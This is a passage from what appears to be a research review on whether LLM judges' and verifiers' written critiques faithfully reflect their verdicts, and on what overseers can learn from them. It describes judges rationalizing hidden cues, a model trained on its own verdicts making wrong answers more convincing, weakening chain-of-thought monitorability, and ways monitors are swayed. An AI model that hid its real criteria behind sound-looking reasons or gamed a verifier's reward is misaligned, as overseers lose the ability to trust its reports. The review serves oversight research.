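| None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Verdict-only reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Verdict and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge's reasons worse but left the smaller judge's about the same, so it doesn't always make reasons worse. Rewarding the reasons improved them in both judges but raised accuracy by less than a point over verdict-only training.

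Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a judge with a bonus for right verdicts whose critiques resembled a human's. For examples without a human critique, they trained another model to predict the bonus. Their 7-billion-parameter judge did better on all seven benchmarks than a version trained without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, against 61.6% without the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to 2 points than 3.

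They also tested whether the critiques were useful to another model. Gemini-2.5-Pro rewrote answers, making only the changes a critique called for. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct with critiques from the judge trained with the bonus, and 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. On mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. Critiques from the judge trained with the bonus evidently contained more useful information, at least about code.

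### Comparing reasons for the same verdict

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, do without reference critiques. Their method, DECERT, grades a judge's reasons on three questions: whether the claims are true and the inferences valid (soundness), whether they address the important differences between the responses (coverage), and whether the verified claims are enough to support the verdict (decision support). The overall quality is

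quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3).

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives 6.62 hours, which is right. Response B converts the units wrongly and gets about five minutes. Two critiques reach the correct verdict, that A is better. One identifies the conversion error and gets a quality score of 0.981. The other describes "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and bases its verdict mostly on A's presentation. Its soundness is 0.232, its coverage 0.5 and its decision support 1, so its quality is (0.232 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.488.

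DECERT trains a judge to prefer the first critique to the second. Both reach the right verdict, so only the reasons can account for the preference. Adding about 3,000 such pairs to verdict-only training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. A case counted as correct only if the judge was right with the responses in both orders. The extra pairs also gave the judge more training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their content.

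Sun and colleagues then edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact, and checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. Llama's reasons did so 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% after. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. In the opening section's graph, this tests the arrow from the solution to the critique. It shows that the critique responds to what the judge reads, but a rationalization could do that too. To test the arrow from the critique to the verdict, the experimenters would have to edit the critique and leave the responses alone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that the reasons faithfully reflect how the judge decides.

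### A sound critique can still be a rationalization

None of these methods rewards a judge for reporting what determined its verdict. Shao et al. and Sun et al. reward soundness, and the other three teams' rewards depend on agreement with reference or human reasons. Training on the reasons could even turn a faithful critique into a rationalization.

Lai and colleagues illustrate Spurious Correctness with a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. The judge chooses the sympathetic response, and its stated reason is that the bullet points make it easier to scan. The reference critique gives empathy as the reason, so the judge's reason counts as spurious. But if the judge did choose based on the bullet points, its critique was faithful and revealed that it was using a poor criterion.

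This judge can earn a reward for better reasons in two ways. It can start choosing based on empathy, or it can keep choosing based on bullet points and write about empathy. On this pair, both earn the full reward and lower the rate of Spurious Correctness, but the second also removes the reader's only sign that something was wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that, with the bonus for human-like critiques, their judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. These critiques read more like a careful reviewer's, but we would expect that whether the judge had become more careful or had only learned how careful reviewers write.

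An experimenter could tell the two apart by using pairs in which the clinical response has the bullet points and the sympathetic one doesn't. A judge that had changed only its prose would choose the clinical response. RM-Bench, which both Wang, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used, includes tests of this kind for style biases. In both studies, judges trained on reasons scored 2 to 4 points higher on it than verdict-only judges. So the training probably changed the verdicts as well as the wording, but the gains are small compared with the changes in the reasons.

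### Whether sounder reasons generalize better

Supporters of these methods can reply that what causes a verdict matters less if sound reasons predict how well a judge will work on new material. The most direct data come from Lai and colleagues, who trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with each of several judges as the reward and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate as judges, but RRM-32B had much more Spurious Correctness. Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but got worse with RRM-32B even as its reward rose.

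Across the seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained model's average score, while the share of verdicts that were right and had acceptable reasons had a correlation of 0.95. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published averages are 0.81 and 0.90. On the other two benchmarks, the same six judges give 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy, and 0.81 and 0.92 for right verdicts with acceptable reasons. Counting only right verdicts with acceptable reasons still predicts the trained model's score better than accuracy does, but the advantage is smaller than in the seven-judge HelpSteer3 results, and six judges are too few to measure it precisely.

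The controlled comparisons point the same way:

| Study | Measure of the trained model | Verdict-only judge | Judge trained on reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judges | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judges | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
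| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Share of head-to-head wins | 39.4 | 52.3 |

The gain on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but the gain on creative writing is well outside it. The head-to-head result averages the choices of four other language models. The winning model's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. One exception was a test of following instructions, where Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge trained on reasons produced a worse model than the verdict-only judge did (26.9 against 30.3). Sun and colleagues tested DECERT only on judging, so their results don't bear on this point.

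This is good evidence that training on reasons produces better judges, but a judge can benefit without using its written reasons. A label indicates only which response is better, while a list of reasons also identifies the features to look for. The judge could learn to detect those features as it reads and use them to reach a verdict before it writes anything. To test this, an experimenter could have Lai and colleagues' judge trained on reasons and their verdict-only judge each give a verdict without writing. If the first judge kept its advantage, the training had improved how it reads the responses. If the advantage disappeared, the judge needed to write, and swapping critiques between the two judges would show whether the content of the reasons helped.

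## What overseers can and cannot learn from a critique

People read critiques for several purposes, and not all of them require knowing whether the verifier used its written reasons. An overseer may want to check one verdict, find the verifier's biases, or decide whether to trust it on steps that nobody can check. A developer may want to train another model on the verifier's output.

### Four uses of a critique

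An overseer needs only a sound critique to check one verdict. The imagined verifier from the opening section rejects a step whenever the number on the right goes down, but it can still write "Adding 6 to both sides gives 18, not 6." A reader can add 6 to 12 and see that the step is wrong without knowing anything about the verifier.

An overseer needs faithful critiques, even unsound ones, to find a systematic bias. "The number on the right went down from 12 to 6" is a poor reason to reject a step but a useful clue about the verifier. An overseer who read twenty critiques like it would know the rule the verifier follows, which twenty sound critiques about addition would conceal. The critiques also have to mention earlier causes, such as the teacher's note.

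An overseer also needs faithful critiques to decide when to trust a verifier on steps that no one can check. The overseer has seen good verdicts on easy steps and wants to know whether the method that produced them will work on hard ones. Doing the algebra might still work when the algebra is longer, but watching whether a number falls will not. Soundness doesn't help, because nobody can check the critique's claims about these steps either. Even a faithful critique isn't enough, since a method that works on easy steps may fail on hard ones.

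When a verifier is used to train another model, the requirement for its critique depends on what that model receives. If a solver reads the critique and revises its work, the critique should be sound. If the solver receives only a reward based on the verdict, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, it will learn to satisfy whatever determines the verdict. If the imagined verifier supplied the reward, the solver could learn to write steps in which the number on the right never falls. A developer who read faithful critiques would see this risk before training.

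An experiment with a model that judged whole answers shows how large the problem can become. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

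### Whether the origin of a good reason matters

Some would argue that a critique's origin is irrelevant if the critique supplies something a reader can check. A counterexample refutes a conjecture whether its author found it by insight or by luck. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that suit this argument, although its aim is to compare models on problems too hard for people to mark. It defines a witness as something that certifies an error and that a checker can verify from a local excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test case or a contradiction between two lines. A critique is a claim together with a witness sufficient to evaluate the claim. The checker has a limited budget and can uphold the witness, reject it or leave it unresolved. The critique is valid if the checker upholds the witness, regardless of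 how the critic arrived at the claim.

"Adding 6 to both sides gives 18, not 6" fits this definition because it includes a witness to the error, namely the sum, while "The solver has misunderstood equations" includes none.

In Marro and colleagues' experiment, eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. When a panel of models didn't agree about a criticism, people with master's or doctoral qualifications decided. Replacing those people with a model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking of the eight (rank correlations were at least 0.98). Judging a criticism therefore seems to take much less ability than solving the problem. However, the people could use language models as tools, so their decisions weren't fully independent of models.

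The opposing argument is that an unreported cause will affect the verdict again on a step that no one can check. An overseer who reads a sound critique of "3x = 6" will probably conclude that the verifier can do algebra. If a falling number decided the verdict, that conclusion is wrong, and the quality of the critique misled the overseer.

The algebra example supports the argument from checking. Suppose the imagined verifier reads "2x + 6 = 12" followed by "2x = 6". The step is correct, but the verifier rejects it because the number on the right-hand side has fallen, and it has to write something false to justify the verdict, such as "12 − 6 is 8". Then it reads "2x − 6 = 12" followed by "2x = 20". The step is wrong, but the verifier passes it because the number has risen, and writes "The solver adds 6 to both sides to isolate 2x". A reader who does the arithmetic will catch both wrong verdicts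 without learning about the hidden rule that caused them, but this requires the reader to do the checking that the verifier was supposed to do.

Even in a long proof, a critique can be easy to check. Suppose the verifier rejects this step on page 10 of a forty-page proof: "At every point between 0 and 1 these functions shrink to zero, so the areas under their graphs shrink to zero too." Its counterexample is a triangle whose base runs from 0 to 2/n and whose height is n. The area is always 1, but the base shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the graph eventually drops to zero at any given point and stays there. A reader can confirm this in a minute without following the rest of the proof.

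Even here, a reader can't judge the counterexample without knowing what the rest of the proof assumes. If page 3 establishes that none of the functions exceeds 5, the step is valid, and the triangles don't qualify because they grow taller without limit.

Now suppose the verifier rejected this step only because it was one line long. On page 35, the proof makes a similar inference in two pages of dense notation, with an error in the middle. The verifier passes it and writes "The bound from Lemma 7 applies, so the areas converge." To check that, a reader would have to work through Lemma 7 and confirm its conditions hold, which could take days. The counterexample on page 10 was a good reason to reject that step, but not to trust the verdict on page 35. The argument from recurrence is right in this case, because the length of the step decided both verdicts, though the reasons in both critiques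 were mathematical.

Overseers can't detect an unfaithful critique from its text alone, so they would need to rely on experiments like those in the earlier sections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reaches a similar conclusion about the reasoning that models write as they work. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol was, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, although preserving such monitoring remains a core goal of OpenAI's research.

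### Why "this step is correct" offers less to check

A single witness can show that a step is wrong, but showing that a step is right usually takes more. For a line of arithmetic, the verifier can supply a recomputed value ("12 + 6 is 18, as written"), which the reader can check completely. For the step on page 35, the verifier would need to give a full derivation and confirm every condition of Lemma 7. A critique containing only "this follows from Lemma 7" shows the reader where to start checking.

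Marro and colleagues accept this limit. If no critic produces a valid witness, they conclude only that the answer survived these critics within this budget. Their data also give a rough idea of how often surviving answers are wrong. They compared pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had proved wrong, and GPT-5.4 classified 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as incompatible, so at least one answer in each must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from frontier models. This comparison can miss errors because two models may make the same mistake.

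The asymmetry also affects which mistakes an overseer notices. An overseer who reads only the critiques of rejected steps will find false rejections but miss every error the verifier accepted. Reading the critiques of accepted steps takes far longer because most steps are correct, and each of these critiques offers less to check.

One partial remedy is to let the critic object that a step can't be checked. Marro and colleagues call this an obscurity claim, and its witness is the gap itself, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim without a justification. A step verifier could likewise reject the appeal to Lemma 7 until the solver shows that the lemma's conditions hold. But it would also reject some steps that are correct but terse.

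### How explanations affect those who read them

A checkable critique is useful only if the reader checks it with an open mind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%).

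After doing the research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims may have raised confidence in its conclusion. Readers of a long critique could make the same mistake if they confirm nine true sentences and then trust a verdict that depends on the tenth.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group's answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without the research questions. Ten other people who used only web searches also averaged 73%.

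In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a model's arguments for both options before they questioned the model. This didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, those participants did better when the model was wrong. An overseer could check a step in a similar way, by reading the best case for "correct" beside the best case for "incorrect". At least one of those texts would be written to support an assigned verdict, so the overseer would be giving up on faithfulness and relying entirely on their own ability to compare the two.

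Models can also become more accepting of answers when they read explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges to assess answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They changed only the explanation attached to each of the 96 wrong and 84 correct answers. The table gives the average rejection rates.

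| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 13 points, and an ordinary justification did as much damage as an argument written to persuade. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers. Cai and colleagues separate the judges' ability to distinguish right from wrong answers from their general willingness to accept, using two measures from signal detection theory. Let W be the rejection rate for wrong answers and C the rate for correct ones, and let z convert each rate to its position on a standard normal curve. Then

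discriminability = z(W) − z(C)

criterion = [z(W) + z(C)] / 2.

A lower criterion means a judge is more willing to accept. Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises discriminability only from 0.54 to 0.61. The team calculated the changes for each judge and found an average criterion shift of −0.39 and no clear change in discriminability.

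Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, even though the judges missed more of the errors, because they also accepted more of the correct answers, which offset most of the loss. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same rates would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%, with the judges still missing more of the errors. Most steps in a solution are correct, so a study of step verifiers should report the rejection rates for correct and incorrect steps separately.

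The effect varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers when explanations accompanied them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Five models, acting as overseers, judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, an account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made. Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail in the trace. But when the reviews used as evidence didn't name the restaurant, the overseers also rejected 39% of correct recommendations that had no trace and 60% of those with a detailed one.

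The worst-affected overseer, Qwen3-next-80b, went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96% with the most elaborate trace. Naming the restaurant in each review lowered the 96% rate to 65%. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Qwen3-next-80b's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

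Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues always displayed the review that exposed the error, so overseers could find it by reading, while the judges in the image study had to find the error in a picture. The explanations also differed. In the traces, the model claimed to have checked the budget and found it satisfactory, but gave no specific reason. Generic explanations with no specific support, which Cai and colleagues tested, also made judges slightly more likely to reject. Specific reasons may encourage acceptance while bare assurances arouse suspicion, but neither study tested this directly.

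In both studies, the explanation argued for the work that the judge was assessing. A verifier's critique comments on someone else's work, so applying the results to overseers who read critiques relies on an inference that the verdict is like the work and the critique is like its defence. If this inference holds, a specific critique will make an overseer more willing to accept a verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

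### What the practical responses fix

Developers can respond to these problems in several ways, each of which leaves something unsolved.

| Response | What it can fix | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record the evidence before the verdict | Reasons picked to fit a verdict already in the text | Cues that influence the evidence itself |
| Commit to an answer before using the candidate's | Accepting a wrong answer because it looks right | The judge's own errors, and steps with no single answer |
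| Rerun with a cue swapped | Reliance on that cue, whether or not the critique mentions it | Cues that nobody thought to swap |
| Check the critique with a separate model | False claims and reasons that don't support the verdict | Sound critiques of verdicts with a hidden cause |

Tapwal and colleagues had judges of summaries record the evidence first, but a judge can still silently reach a verdict while reading.

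Zhou tested a stricter requirement, that the judge commit to its own answer, on the wrong answers that the Qwen3 model had learned to make convincing. The judge could see the candidate answer under both prompts. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write "My answer:" and its own solution before any comparison.

A judge that commits to a verdict first has only two options, and it can choose based on how convincing the candidate looks. Everything it writes afterward can then defend that choice. If the judge instead commits to its own answer first, it has to produce a value, such as 18, that contains no assessment of the candidate. A reader or a simple program can then get the verdict by comparing the two answers. If the candidate is 6, a judge that has written 18 can't accept it without obviously contradicting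 itself.

This also limits how often the judge can accept a wrong answer. Suppose that it works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy,

where the accuracy is for problems on which the candidate is wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems overall, which suggests a ceiling of about 7%. The 71.9% under the recompute prompt is far above that, so the judge can't have been following an independent solve-and-match procedure.

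Committing to its own solution first does little to limit a judge that can't solve the problems. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs, then compared how often each judge approved its choices with how often those programs passed their tests. Committing first reduced the excess of approvals over passes from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

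That may be one reason the benefit was smaller in the image study, where ten judges were told to answer the question before assessing the candidate. Their rejection rate for wrong answers rose by only 13% in relative terms. The full set of 14 judges answered just 52% of the questions correctly on their own, so even an exact-match rule would have allowed many false acceptances.

A step verifier would need to commit to an answer that can be compared with the proposed step. If it reads "3x − 6 = 12" and writes its own next line, it may reasonably write "x − 2 = 4", which matches neither "3x = 6" nor "3x = 18". Overseers should instead ask it for the value of 3x, with the proposed step hidden so that it can't copy the 6. The step on page 35 has no value to ask for. Asking whether the areas converge would only produce another yes-or-no judgement, and comparing two derivations would also take judgement.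 Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.

Besides reversing a label, an experimenter can look for a hidden cause without relying on the critique by rewriting a step so that its mathematics stays the same but the suspected cue reverses. Multiplying both sides of each equation in the algebra example by −1 turns the first line into "−3x + 6 = −12" and the wrong step into "−3x = −6". The error is the same, but the number on the right now rises from −12 to −6 instead of falling. A verifier that does the addition will reject both versions, while the imagined verifier will pass the second. This test can show the overseer a bias that an unfaithful critique omits, but only if someone suspects the rule.

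A separate model can check whether a critique's claims are true, as DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier does. Asking the verifier to check its own critiques is less promising, because the critique-writing reward model discussed earlier failed to detect when a response was manipulating it. But a separate model may share the verifier's weaknesses. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. After training made wrong answers more convincing, all three still accepted 65% of them on average over three runs. These judges assessed answers, so applying the result to models that check critiques is an inference.

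Chen and colleagues suggest having different models check the trace and judge the output, so that one model's account doesn't sway the other's decision. For a critique, it may be best to give the second model only the narrow claim to check, such as whether 12 + 6 is 18 or whether the triangles all have area 1, without the verdict or the surrounding prose. This works when the critique contains a witness. For a claim like "The bound from Lemma 7 applies", an overseer would first have to break it into the lemma's separate conditions and give the second model the pages of the proof on which each one depends.
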